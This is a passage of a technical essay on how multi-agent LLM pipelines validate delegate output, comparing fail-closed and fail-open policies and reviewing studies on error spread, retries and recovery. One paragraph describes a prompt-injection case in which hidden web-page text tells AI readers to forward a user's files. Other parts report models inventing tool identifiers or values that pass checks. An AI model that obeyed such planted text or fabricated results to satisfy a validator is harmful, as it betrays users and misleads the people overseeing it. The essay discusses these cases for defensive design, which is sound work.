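Programs are better at checking the form of a reply, such as whether it can be parsed, than its meaning, such as whether the chosen action makes sense, so they can accept a well-formed reply that is wrong. In one of the study's tests, JARVIS prompted a model to pick a tool from an empty list. In all five runs, the model made up an identifier that matched a real tool in the catalogue, and JARVIS accepted it. No attacker was involved, and JARVIS would have caught the mistake by comparing the answer with the list.

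Some conditions that seem to be about meaning can be turned into checks on form. In *SilentProbe* (2026), researchers sent faulty requests to commercial services from 27 vendors. When the service's machine-readable description included the rule that the request broke, the service returned an error in all 111 cases. When only the written documentation stated the rule, the service gave no sign of a problem in 44 of 61 cases. An agent could easily mistake such a failure for a search that found nothing, and the models detected the problem in just 12% of cases. Adding the permitted values to the machine-readable description reduced silent failures from 88 out of 88 to none out of 89.

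Other conditions can still only be checked by reading the result, and using another model to do this does not always help. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) covers services that return a well-formed answer containing the wrong number. Agents without protection gave wrong final answers 74% of the time. The rate was similar when a reviewer model checked each call, another model judged the results, or the software attached a warning to suspicious results.

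A different system tested the numbers against relationships that correct answers must satisfy. For example, the number of samples that meet two conditions can't be larger than the number that meet one of them. Withholding values that failed these tests reduced wrong answers to 1.7%, but the agent usually had to say that it could not determine the answer. A wrong number that satisfied the relationships would also still pass.

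A failed form check can also hide a more serious problem. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026) examined the replies of nine models that had to follow a data format. When a model wrapped its reply in code-block markers, the parser reported the markers but not the violations inside. A delegator that receives this error learns only about the markers, and if the delegate fixes nothing else, the next attempt may fail because of violations that were already in the first.

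### Silent fail-open in three programs

Weng and colleagues use "fail-open handling" for code that should reject an invalid reply but instead substitutes a default or passes the failure on as a normal result. They found it in 30 of the 40 systems. Fail-open handling makes up a small part of all the gaps (146), but it accounts for 57 of the 130 "conflicting" verdicts (44%), a verdict given when the program allows exactly what the expected contract forbids.

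This is the silent kind of fail-open, and the default may just be whatever the developer wrote to keep the program from crashing. The default doesn't have to be permissive. JARVIS does nothing by default, which may be harmless or may leave a task undone, but the program still treats an unclear reply as a decision. Similarly, LDP marks the contract as satisfied when it skips a check for lack of data.

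Gemini CLI's optional policy enforcer shows how such a default can undo other safeguards. If a tool has no security policy, the enforcer asks the model to judge the call against an empty policy. If the model's reply is missing or unreadable, the enforcer approves the call, so the two guards behind it never receive an error to act on.

If the model service went down for an hour, the enforcer would approve every call it handled during that hour, and the guards could not distinguish those approvals from real ones. A declared fail-open policy could also let the calls through, but it would mark them as unchecked so that somebody could review them after the service recovered.

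STORM, a system that writes encyclopedia-style articles, asks a model whether a user's topic is appropriate and tells it to answer "Yes." or to begin with "No." and give a reason. The fault is a single comparison in the code, which approves the topic unless the reply starts with "No". A reply that begins with a lowercase "no" or a refusal to answer therefore counts as approval.

Testing for "Yes" instead would reverse the default. Some acceptable topics would then fail because the model phrased its approval differently, but users would probably complain, and the developers would find out. With the current test, nobody has a reason to complain when a bad topic gets through. Saltzer and Schroeder made this argument about permissions, and it applies well here because a person is waiting for the answer.

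Skyvern, which operates a web browser, has the opposite problem. Its policy engine denied a click in every run of the study's test, but the code that carries out clicks never reads the decision. A developer might run a new policy this way on purpose, to see what it would block before enforcing it. That would amount to declared fail-open, provided somebody looked at the denials. But the policy would not protect an operator who assumed it was active.

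### How many of the gaps matter

Weng and colleagues traced what each program does with the model's output and found that 1,407 of the 1,697 gaps (83%) posed no security threat. Of those 1,407, 716 arose before the model had replied, and other checks made up for 303. Another 137 affected values that never reached security-relevant code, and 84 were in code that is inactive by default or never runs.

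The remaining 290 gaps affected outputs that could cause harm, but the missing condition contributed to the harm in only 114 of them. Fail-open handling accounted for just 23 of the 290 gaps and one of the 114, and fixing that one would have reduced the danger without removing it. Adding an "action not permitted" check would have helped far more often. It would have blocked or narrowed the route to harm in 23 of the 26 cases where its absence left a harmful output possible.

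This is good evidence that silent fail-open rarely creates a security hole by itself. It doesn't show that the other gaps are harmless to a delegator, because the screening excluded any gap whose only effect was a failed run or poorer work. A 900-word summary in place of a 300-word one creates no security risk, but it isn't what the delegator asked for. The screening also excluded code that needs a non-default setting, which may be why Gemini CLI's optional enforcer doesn't affect the results more.

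The 114 gaps amounted to 60 separate faults, and 38 of these caused the predicted problem in tests. Of the other 22, 15 did not cause it because the model refused to produce the harmful value or its provider's safety system blocked it. Another model might produce it. Weng and colleagues wrote patches of 1 to 366 lines that stopped the original problem in all 38 cases, but 15 of the patches left some risk, partly because some conditions require judgment that a simple rule can't provide.

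### What a failure policy can reach

Checks written after a failure are good at catching it if it recurs. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) covers eight weeks of incidents in one working agent system that had thousands of tests and hundreds of automated checks. The tests and checks prevented none of the new kinds of silent failure, but they stopped 87% of them from recurring. A person reading the output was the best detector of new failures.

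A failure policy applies only to the violations that the validator reports. Let *v* be the share of results that break the contract, *d* the share of these violations that the validator reports, and *f* the share of sound results that it reports by mistake. The outcomes are as follows.

| Result | Share of all results | Under fail-closed | Under fail-open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation, reported | *v* × *d* | Rejected | Accepted, with a record |
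| Violation, missed | *v* × (1 − *d*) | Accepted, no record | Accepted, no record |
| Sound, reported by mistake | (1 − *v*) × *f* | Rejected | Accepted, with a false record |
| Sound, not reported | (1 − *v*) × (1 − *f*) | Accepted | Accepted |

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 results break the contract, and that the validator flags 60% of these and 5% of the other 800. Fail-closed rejects the 160 flagged results, including 40 that met every condition. Fail-open accepts all 1,000 results, with the same 160 flagged. Under both policies, 80 bad results are accepted without a flag. A validator that caught 90% of violations would reduce that number to 20.

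## What does an accepted faulty result do to later agents?

Fail-open passes every faulty result to the next step, and fail-closed still passes the ones the validator misses. The damage then depends on what later agents do with them.

The next agent usually receives a result as text in its prompt and builds on it. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an imaginary manufacturer. A forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K". A procurement agent then orders materials for 105,000 units, a planning agent books overtime at the factory, and a logistics agent reserves trucks and warehouses. The later agents all do their jobs correctly. The planning agent even has two documents that support the false number, the forecast and the order, but the order is based on the forecast.

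Suppose a validator had recorded a warning about the jump in the forecast, and the delegator had accepted the forecast under fail-open. The warning would change nothing unless the procurement agent's prompt included it, or the program around that agent read it and held the order. The procurement agent would also have to repeat the warning in its own output, or the planning agent would receive an ordinary order for 105,000 units. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) describes this as a handoff problem in which an agent makes an uncertain decision and passes on only the decision, and later agents act on it as if it were settled.

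### False numbers in a four-agent pipeline

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, measured how far false numbers spread in a pipeline that writes financial reports. A Researcher agent extracts figures from company filings, and an Analyst computes changes and ratios. A Writer turns these into a narrative of 300 to 500 words, which a Reviewer checks for consistency. The last three agents see only the previous agent's text. After the Researcher's step, a script changed two or three numbers per question, 346 in total across 140 questions. It shifted dollar amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points.

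In one illustration, Boeing's cost of goods sold is misreported as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The Analyst agent uses the false figure to compute an 8.3% increase, the Writer attributes the increase to supply chain problems, and the Reviewer approves the analysis. The report now has a false figure, a false growth rate and an explanation for something that didn't happen. The Reviewer can't detect this by checking consistency, because the three statements agree.

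Singh and Pawar then ran the pipeline on Gemini 2.5 Flash in three versions: with no check, with one check after the Reviewer, and with a check (which they call a gate) at each of the three handoffs. All the checks use the same code, which compares numbers in the text with reference values. When a gate finds a false number, it marks it as refuted and instructs the next agent to use the corrected figure.

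| | No check | Check at the end | Gates at the handoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| False numbers that reach the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports with none of the false numbers | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality score, from 1 to 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The check at the end works like a fail-open policy, because it can find false numbers but no later agent corrects them. Its small improvement over no check is therefore probably chance. Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than the method. However, their experiment does not isolate timing, because the gates come earlier and can also affect the text. An end check that sent the report back for correction might have done much better.

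The gates lowered the quality score by 0.51 compared with the end check. In 87 of the 266 interventions, the false number disappeared but the later agents didn't include the corrected one, which left a gap in the report. Only one intervention was mistaken, so false alarms were not the cause. The score also measures only internal consistency, so a smooth report built on a false figure can score higher than an accurate one with a gap. Some of the drop may be noise. The two versions without gates should score about the same, because the end check changes nothing, yet they differ by 0.28.

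These gates had the right answers to check against, which many validators lack. Without those answers, GPT-4o flagged 72.0% of the false numbers in the Researcher's text and 50.9% in the final report. Qwen3.5-397B, the best of the other models tested on the Researcher's text, flagged 87.0% there. Dollar amounts were harder to catch than percentages, since a cost that is 13% too high still looks plausible.

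### Why an early gate does more than a late one

Singh and Pawar model the spread of an error as a movement through four states. The error begins as a raw fact, becomes part of a derived figure, then part of a narrative, and finally becomes invisible in an approved report. An error "escapes" at a handoff if the gate there does not catch it. The gates caught 75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7% of the false numbers, so the escape probabilities are 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3%. The model multiplies them to get the share that survives all three gates:

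0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 0.106

According to the model, if 1,000 false numbers enter the pipeline, the first gate stops 754 and leaves 246. The second stops 127 of those and leaves 119, and the third stops only 13, leaving 106. If the pipeline had just one gate, 246 errors would get through with the gate at the first handoff, and 893 with it at the third.

In the real pipeline, 16.2% of the false numbers reached the final reports, compared with the 10.6% the model predicted. Singh and Pawar attribute the difference to changes in how agents write numbers, such as "$71.2 billion" becoming "71.2B". The three gates together caught 76.9% of the errors, only 1.5 percentage points more than the first gate alone. All three run the same code, so a number that gets past one will probably get past the others. The model doesn't account for this, because multiplying the probabilities assumes that each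 gate has a fresh chance of catching an error the previous gate missed. A different kind of check would probably help more than repeating the same one.

The 89.3% figure also makes the last gate look worse than it was, because Singh and Pawar divide each gate's catches by all 346 false numbers, including those that had already disappeared from the text. The next table compares each gate's catches with the false numbers still present. Its last column assumes that a gate can catch a number only if that number is still in the text.

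| Text that the gate checks | False numbers still present, no gates | Still present, with gates | Caught, out of all 346 | Caught, out of those still present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's | 96.8% | 96.8% | 75.4% | 78% |
| Analyst's | 92.2% | 70.2% | 51.7% | 74% |
| Writer's | 65.9% | 24.6% | 10.7% | 43% |

By this measure, the third gate missed a little over half of the remaining errors, not nine out of ten. The early gate still has an advantage, but a smaller one than in the model.

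A better argument for checking early is that later corrections require undoing more work. Before the Analyst's step, someone can fix Boeing's costs by changing one number, but after the Writer's step they also have to recompute the growth rate and delete the explanation. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that an average of 1.0 rounds of faulty output had built up before a correction at the second step, compared with 2.9 at the fourth and 3.9 at the sixth.

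### When later agents correct an error

Errors can shrink as they pass from agent to agent. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten topics, including photosynthesis and blockchain. They split each answer into claims and scored the claims from 0 (fully supported by the evidence) to 1 (not supported at all). In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last.

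They also tracked what happened to individual claims at each handoff:

| What the next agent did with the claim | Share |
|---|---|
| Corrected it | 35.2% |
| Kept the error | 21.3% |
| Weakened the error | 19.4% |
| Deleted the claim | 11.4% |
| Amplified the error | 7.3% |
| "Overcorrected" a true claim | 3.8% |
| Changed the meaning in another way | 1.6% |

The agents therefore corrected errors much more often than they amplified them. But they also lost some true details, and factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769.

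The choice of models explains part of the improvement. Judging by the match between the models' average scores and the scores for each position, GPT-5.3 apparently always went first and Llama 3 70B last in the three-agent chains of the main runs. When Jamshidi and colleagues varied the order, the final score, where lower is better, ranged from 0.263 with Llama last to 0.338 with GPT-5.3 last. Even 0.338 is better than the 0.417 for a single agent, so the chain itself seems to have helped.

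The main difference from the financial pipeline is probably that these later agents had more to check a claim against. Jamshidi and colleagues gave every agent the original question and all the earlier answers, and the topics were general knowledge that the models had probably learned in training. A model that knows how photosynthesis works can correct a false statement about it. The Analyst in Singh and Pawar's pipeline had no filings and was unlikely to know Boeing's exact costs.

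The results also conflict less than they appear to. Even without gates, 39% of the false numbers in the financial pipeline never reached the final report. The biggest drop came at the Writer's step, presumably because a short narrative has no room for every figure. Such omissions remove false numbers without the agent identifying them as false.

Access to earlier material can also prolong an error if that material is faulty. *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (2026) studies chains of agents that pass on judgments after one agent has read planted comments. Keeping the comments out of the later agents' prompts reduced the resulting shift in judgment by 54% over two handoffs. A delegator that accepts a faulty result should therefore be careful about copying it into every later prompt. If the original source is sound, it is more useful to later agents.

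### How many agents receive the error

Agents often work in networks rather than chains. In a star, a central agent hands out tasks and collects the results, while in a mesh all the agents read a shared conversation. Xie and colleagues tested two chains, two stars and two meshes, each built with a different popular framework. They gave one agent a false notice that a data source had moved, and counted how many agents then relied on the notice.

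In five of the six frameworks, every agent eventually adopted the error. In the sixth, a chain built with LangChain, 89.2% of agents did. The error moved through the chains one agent at a time, but in the meshes it reached every agent within three messages. Some of the networks included a reviewer, but it didn't reliably stop the spread.

These rates are probably higher than they would be for an ordinary faulty result, because Xie and colleagues put the notice in the agent's system-level instructions, which models are trained to follow, and nothing in the task contradicted the notice.

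Their model of the spread helps explain why meshes are so vulnerable. Let β be the probability that one agent's message leads another agent to adopt the error in a given round. If *k* agents that have adopted the error send messages independently, the probability of adoption is:

1 − (1 − β)^*k*

Xie and colleagues tested a mesh of five agents with a meaningless codeword in place of a false claim. They estimated β, the chance that an agent adopts the codeword from one sender, at 0.37. At that rate, four senders give an 84% chance of adoption. Agents may also treat agreement as evidence. Reid and colleagues point out that agents can reinforce a claim until it looks like a consensus, even if none of them was very confident in it at first.

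In the star networks, an error that began with the central agent reached every agent, while one that began with a worker reached 9.7% of agents in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI. The central agent in a star is usually the delegator, so its failure policy helps determine whether a worker's error stays local. If the delegator accepts the faulty result and copies it into its next instructions, the error spreads as though it had begun at the centre.

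Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference with questions that require facts from several documents in *From Local Errors to System Failures*. They tested three Qwen models in six kinds of workflow. Accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the model, when all the agents that read the shared input received an error, and by about 2 to 4 points when only one did. For example, with the 14-billion-parameter model, accuracy in a mesh fell from 38% to 8% when all the agents received the error. In a workflow where agents sent each other feedback, it fell from 34% to 28%.

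A faulty result in shared memory is likely to do more harm than the same result in one agent's prompt, partly because no agent has a clean version to compare it with.

### Predicting the spread from each agent's response

Before deploying a system, developers can estimate how far an error will spread from agent to agent. Yu and colleagues ran each task twice, once with a planted error and once without, and used another model to score how much each agent's input and output changed. From these scores, they estimated how strongly each agent responds to an error in its input.

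Their method multiplies these estimates along the route an error takes from agent to agent. Suppose a change of 1 in the Analyst's input changes its output by 0.8, and a change of 1 in the Writer's input changes its output by 0.5. A change of 1 in the Analyst's input then changes the Writer's output by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If the error can also reach the Writer by a second route, the method adds that route's contribution. The full version uses matrices instead of single numbers because it tracks four kinds of error, and one kind can turn into another.

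The predictions ranked the test conditions well. Their rank correlation with the measured spread was 0.83 to 0.85, where 1 means a perfect ranking. A simpler method that related the first input directly to the final output reached only 0.36 to 0.58. The predicted sizes of the changes were less accurate. Their average error was 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, barely better than the simpler method's 0.25 to 0.26. A developer could use these estimates to decide which handoff to check first, but not to calculate how often the system will fail. The tests covered only Qwen models and fixed workflows.

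### Late, expensive and badly formatted results

The four studies planted false or unsupported claims, and Yu and colleagues also planted irrelevant content and content that departed from its source. None of the studies planted a late, over-budget or badly formatted result, so their rates provide little evidence about the violations that LDP can detect.

A token overrun probably won't affect later agents through the text they receive. A 300-word summary doesn't show whether the delegate used 6,000 tokens or 8,200, so the next agent does the same work either way. The delegator has less money left for later steps, but the report is no less accurate. A late summary delays everything that depends on it, but adds no false content unless the information has gone out of date. A summary of 900 words instead of 300 adds roughly 800 tokens to every later prompt that includes it.

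The effects of format violations are harder to predict. A missing field may stop the next program, and then somebody will notice. But if the program replaces a missing revenue figure with zero, later agents can pass on that zero like any other false number.

So LDP 0.2.0 checks for the contract violations least likely to corrupt later work, and the false claims that spread in these studies would pass under either a fail-closed or a fail-open policy.

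### Does the next agent heed a warning?

Fail-open would be safer if agents reliably acted on warnings. No experiment appears to have attached a warning about a contract violation to a faulty result and measured the warning's separate effect on the next agent, but some related tests give reasons to doubt that agents would reliably act on it.

The notes in Singh and Pawar's pipeline are the closest equivalent. The first gate flagged 75.4% of the false numbers, with instructions for the Analyst to use the corrected figures. Removing every flagged number would have left at most about a quarter of the false numbers in the Analyst's text, but 70.2% remained, compared with 92.2% without gates. The Analyst may have mentioned some of these in order to correct them. After the second gate, the share fell to 24.6%, though the Writer would have dropped some numbers anyway.

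The earlier tests of services that return wrong numbers point to the same conclusion, since warnings barely helped but withholding the suspicious values did help. However, those warnings were about data from a service, not work from another agent.

Xie and colleagues tested a protective layer that checks each claim before passing it on. With the full layer, at least 89% of runs ended without the planted error in the final output. When they stopped the layer from blocking messages or sending them back, only 3.1% did, about the same as the 2.2% with no protection. The checks still ran, and the system used almost five times as many tokens as with no protection. Detecting an error but letting it through therefore achieved almost nothing, although these runs used planted messages and the result doesn't isolate the effect of a warning.

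One setting of the layer forwards unverified claims with an uncertainty tag. This setting kept the error out of the final output in 89% of runs, compared with 94% when the layer verified every uncertain claim. But it also blocks claims that contradict confirmed facts, so the tags may have contributed little to this result.

*When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail* (2026) compares two strategies that are closer to fail-closed and fail-open policies. One blocks messages in which the sending model had low confidence. The other delivers them with a confidence score and an instruction to give low-scoring messages less weight. The score comes from the probabilities the model assigned to its words, so a false number produced with high confidence would arrive with a high score. Detecting a contract violation doesn't depend on the model's confidence, because a validator compares the result with a stated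 condition.

Software can act on a warning instead of leaving it to the next model's judgment. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026) gives an example of a system that recommends human review when evidence is weak. Similarly, a delegator's program could read the violation record and hold the next step until someone has looked at the result.

For their own pipeline, Singh and Pawar suggest putting the correct value into the next agent's prompt. This should work well for a figure that the validator can look up. It won't help with a condition such as "No speculative projections", where the validator may detect a bad sentence but has no correct one to replace it with.

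## What does rejection cost, and how can the task recover?

A rejected result cannot mislead later agents, but it leaves them with nothing to work on. If the delegator has no way to recover, one violation ends the whole task.

### A five-step example

Suppose a task has five steps and the validator flags each step's result 10% of the time. Under fail-closed with no recovery, a run finishes only if all five results pass, which happens in 59% of runs (0.9^5). Under fail-open, every run finishes, but 41% contain at least one violation.

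Now suppose the delegator retries each rejected step once, and let *r* be the share of retries that succeed. A step then fails for good with probability 0.1 × (1 − *r*), so the share of runs that finish is:

(1 − 0.1 × (1 − *r*))^5

| Policy | Runs that finish | Runs that finish with no flagged violation | Step attempts per finished run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-closed, no retry | 59% | 59% | 6.9 |
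| Fail-closed, half of retries succeed | 77% | 77% | 6.4 |
| Fail-closed, 90% of retries succeed | 95% | 95% | 5.7 |
| Fail-open | 100% | 59% | 5.0 |

The last column includes the work in abandoned runs. A retry adds an attempt but often preserves the results of earlier steps, so retrying reduces the work per finished run. It saves the most work late in the task, when a rejection would otherwise discard four good results.

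The example gives every step its own retry. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) points out that a retry budget shared across a chain leaves fewer retries per step as the chain grows. If the delegator has only one retry for the whole task, and 90% of retries succeed, 89% of five-step runs finish instead of 95%. With twenty steps, 36% finish instead of 82%.

All these figures assume that violations are independent, both between steps and between attempts. They may overstate how many runs need a retry, because violations could be concentrated in the same runs. If the same 10% of runs went wrong at every step, the other 90% would finish without any retry. The figures also usually overstate how often a retry succeeds, because a step that has failed once is often a hard one, and a second attempt at it is less than 90% likely to pass.

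### Why repeated attempts fail together

In *Bank-World* (2026), models attempted each of 25 banking tasks eight times. Anthropic's Opus passed six tasks every time and never passed eight others, so retrying those eight would only have added expense.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) found the same pattern when coding agents worked through chains of 20 requests. The models completed 38% to 67% of the chains on the first attempt, and 60% to 84% in at least one of eight attempts. Retrying helped, but far less than it would have if the attempts were independent. Even at the lowest average pass rate, 39% per attempt, eight independent attempts would complete 98% of the chains.

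One possible reason is that a failed attempt stays in the model's context, the text it reads before it answers, and misleads the next attempt. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, built a model of this. The first attempt succeeds with probability *p*₀ and every later one with a lower probability *p*₁, so the chance of success within *K* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*₀) × (1 − *p*₁)^(*K* − 1)

Yang applied the formula to Verdent, a commercial coding agent, which fixed 76.1% of a set of software bugs on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. If the attempts had been independent, Verdent would have fixed 98.6% within three. The formula matches the data if later attempts succeed only 11.3% of the time, but Yang calculated the 11.3% from the 81.2%, so the match is not evidence for the explanation.

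Another agent in the same paper started each attempt afresh and fell even further short of its prediction, solving 49.5% of its tasks within five attempts compared with a predicted 86.7%. No earlier failure could have misled it, so differences in task difficulty are enough to produce a large gap. Clearing the context before a retry is easy and worth trying, but Yang's proof that it always helps assumes that the old attempt does harm.

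These three studies counted failed tasks rather than broken contracts. Retries after a failed format check have worked better, especially when the model was told what was wrong.

### Retrying with the violation named

*Why Does Structured Output Fail?* measured a three-step pipeline that allowed up to three retries per step and added the validator's error to each retry. Only 75.7% of first attempts passed, yet 948 of 973 runs finished.

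Most of the failures came from Claude Haiku 4.5. All 475 of its first attempts failed because it wrapped every reply in code-block markers. It passed on the second attempt in 240 cases and eventually in 451. In the other 24, the same field was too long on every attempt. The early error messages mentioned only the markers, so in 23 of these 24 cases the model had only one retry after being told the length limit. Haiku needed more than nine attempts per finished run, compared with three if every attempt had passed.

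An error message can also identify the violation but give the model little information for fixing it. *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (Ray and Goyal, 2026) tested this with 50 small text-adventure games. A model wrote a plan of up to four commands, and a validator ran the plan and reported the first invalid command. In one game, the plan included opening a chest that was already open. The plain error stated only that the command was not admissible. When a fuller version also listed commands that would work at that point, such as taking a spork from the chest, the model's next plan won the game.

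| What the model received after a failure | Games won, Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | Games won, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| The plain error | 14 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| The location and the rejected command | 18 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| The same plus valid commands, in prose | 35 of 50 | 29 of 50 |
| The same plus valid commands, in named fields | 36 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

Each model could make four calls per game. Ray and Goyal also tried a limit of eight calls on 15 of the games, but neither model won any more games with the plain error, which gave the models no new information.

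Named fields barely improved on prose, so a typed error probably helps a delegate more through its content than its format. For the summary task, "900 words, limit 300" is more useful than "contract violated". But the gains would probably be smaller than in a game, because a validator can list valid alternatives to a game command but rarely to a summary. Both models were also small by current standards.

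### What each recovery route needs

A retry is one of five ways to recover from a rejection, and they make different use of the partial output.

| Route | What it needs from the partial output | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | Nothing, though the faulty passage helps to explain the error | Hard steps tend to fail again |
| Repair | The full text | Works only for violations that editing can fix |
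| Reroute to another delegate | Nothing, if the new delegate has the original source | Other models often fail in the same place |
| Override the rejection | The full result, and some evidence of its quality | The broken condition may still matter later |
| Ask a person | The result, the violation and the source, in readable form | People are slow and few |

Repairing a result can use far fewer tokens than retrying the task. To cut a 900-word summary to 300 words, a model reads about 1,200 tokens and writes about 400, whereas a fresh attempt might use the full 6,000. Some repairs don't need a model. In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, deleting the code-block markers around 681 replies made 327 of them valid. The other 354 had another violation, so a program should run the validator again after every repair.

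However, repair cannot fix any violation that LDP can detect, because editing a result does not recover the time or money already spent. A retry adds to the delay or the bill. If the overrun is isolated and the summary is good, overriding the rejection is usually the sensible choice.

An override also makes sense when the limit itself is wrong. In the same study, one field had a limit of 250 characters, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 exceeded it eight times, with texts of 251 to 315 characters. Raising the limits on this and two other fields made all 18 of the model's length failures valid. A delegator that keeps overriding the same condition should probably change the contract. But if the limit exists because a database column holds only 250 characters, an override just moves the failure to the next step.

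Rerouting works best when the problem is specific to one delegate, such as a high price or a service that is down. It is less reliable when the task itself is hard. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, when two models both failed somewhere in a chain, they first failed at the same request in 44.6% of cases. If their failures were independent, this would have happened in 5.4% of cases.

In the first paper on LDP, Prakash (2026) reported that after a communication failure, 100% of tasks with a fallback were completed, compared with 35% of tasks without a fallback. The fallback keeps the same delegate but changes the message format. If two agents cannot exchange structured data, for example, they switch to a simpler format and, as a last resort, to plain text, which every LDP delegate must support. The figures come from 40 simulated failures, and Prakash cautions that they follow from the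 rules of the simulation. They provide no evidence about recovery after a contract violation.

Asking a person is the most flexible option, but it does not scale. In the five-step example, if people resolved each rejection and let the run continue, 1,000 runs would produce about 500 rejections. AWS's *Predictable task execution*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, recommends sorting agents' actions by how risky they are and how easy they are to undo. Agents carry out routine actions alone, notify a person about others, and wait for approval only for the most serious. AWS also recommends setting a time limit on each approval request and choosing someone else to ask if it expires. Without these, a rejected task can wait indefinitely for someone who is away.

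### Half-finished actions and planted instructions

A retry can do harm if the rejected attempt has already changed something. Suppose a delegate sends a payment and the connection drops before the bank's confirmation arrives. The result looks like a failure, but a retry may pay the supplier twice.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) tested a safeguard that checks the state of the outside system before allowing a retry. Agents with the safeguard produced far fewer duplicate actions and still completed most of their tasks. The safeguard fails if the outside system's records are out of date. A more dependable solution is an idempotency key, a unique label the agent sends with a request so that the service carries out the request only once, even if it arrives several times.

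Rejecting an action before it runs avoids the problem. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, describe a system called ContrAgent that checks each tool call against rules about order, amounts and permissions. Suppose a rule requires approval before a refund, and the agent tries to issue the refund first:

1. ContrAgent provisionally adds the refund to its record of the agent's actions and finds that it would break the rule.
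2. It blocks the call, so no money moves.
3. It removes the refund from its record. Otherwise a rule limiting the number of refunds would count one that never happened.
4. It sends the agent a message that identifies the rule, explains the rejection and gives the required next step, in this case to check the policy.
5. The agent can follow the advice and try again.

This rollback covers only ContrAgent's own record and cannot undo a tool call that has already run.

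Xiao and colleagues tested the system on customer-service tasks in seven fields, including banking and healthcare. The company's procedures permitted some tasks and forbade others.

| Method (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 91% | 32% |
| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

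Strict rejection therefore barely reduced the number of completed tasks. The rules were precise, so the system blocked few permitted actions, and each rejection came before the agent had wasted much effort. The second model blocked just as many forbidden tasks but also rejected most of the permitted ones. In healthcare, ContrAgent's completion rate fell from 90% to 83% because the agent did not try again after receiving the rejection message, although it was free to. Xiao and colleagues did not run the system without its messages, so the results do not show how much the feedback helped.

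Rejected output can also contain planted instructions. An attacker might hide an instruction in a web page for any AI system that reads it to forward the user's files to a certain address. If the delegate copies the instruction into its summary and the delegator pastes that summary into a repair prompt, a second model reads it. A summary rejected only for being late or expensive is no more suspicious than one that passed. But if the violation concerns safety, or the output contains instructions that nobody requested, the delegator should discard the text and start again from the original source.

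For such cases, a delegator could use ContrAgent's rule, which blocks an action if its target, such as an email address, came from a tool's output, the user never mentioned it, and the task does not call for it. When Xiao and colleagues applied the rule to recorded attacks on 22 models, the share that succeeded fell from 18.0% to 5.3%. They took the list of legitimate targets partly from the benchmark's own solutions, which a real delegator would not have. Most of the attacks that still succeeded involved no harmful tool call. Some only changed the agent's written answer, and planted text could change a repaired summary in the same way.

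### A formula for drift and correction

In a long session, an agent may need many small corrections instead of one retry. *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) tries to predict how far an agent will stray under steady correction. Its contracts have hard conditions, which the agent must never break, and soft conditions, which it may break if it complies again within a set number of steps.

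Bhardwaj measures drift, *D*, on a scale from 0 to 1. It combines the share of broken conditions with the change in the agent's usual mix of actions. Drift builds up at a constant rate α, and correction removes it at a rate of γ times its current level. Apart from random noise, the change in drift per turn is α − γ*D*. The two forces balance when drift reaches:

*D** = α/γ

For example, if each turn adds 0.02 of drift and correction removes 20% of the accumulated drift per turn, *D** is 0.02/0.2 = 0.1. At that level, correction removes the same 0.02 that each turn adds. Doubling the correction rate to 40% would halve *D** to 0.05.

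The formula gives a long-run average, so noise can push drift above it. It also assumes that both rates stay constant and that the session lasts long enough for drift to settle. With the numbers above, an agent that starts with no drift reaches about 0.07 after six turns and 0.09 after twelve. Bhardwaj's theorem requires γ > α, but this ensures only that *D** is below 1, which is *D*'s maximum by definition. A developer who wants a useful limit has to measure both rates and choose a much stronger correction.

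The experiments, in which agents gave financial advice, support the formula only weakly. In 12-turn sessions, GPT-5.2's drift stayed near 0.08 for eight turns and then doubled to 0.17, so it had not settled. Bhardwaj did not calculate drift for agents without a contract, so these figures have no baseline. A further test removed the recovery step, in which the software prompts the model again after a soft violation. GPT-5.2 averaged 6.07 soft violations per session both with and without recovery, and the other three models' counts did not change either. An overall reliability score fell by about 0.2 without recovery, but recovery is one component of that score.

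The recovery rates in the 12-turn sessions are more informative. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 recovered from all their soft violations, Llama 3.3 70B from 50%, and Mistral Large 3 from 17%. If retries in the five-step example succeeded 17% of the time, completion would rise only from 59% to 65%. Developers should therefore measure their model's recovery rate before relying on retries. They also have to arrange the correction themselves, because by default Bhardwaj's library only sends a notification when an agent breaks a soft condition.

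### Invented values that pass the check

Critics of strict validation worry that a model will make something up when it cannot meet a condition honestly. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) found that this happens often. In one test, 13 models described the public reaction to a social-media post. They could see that it had 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but not what any reply said, so the honest answer was that they didn't know.

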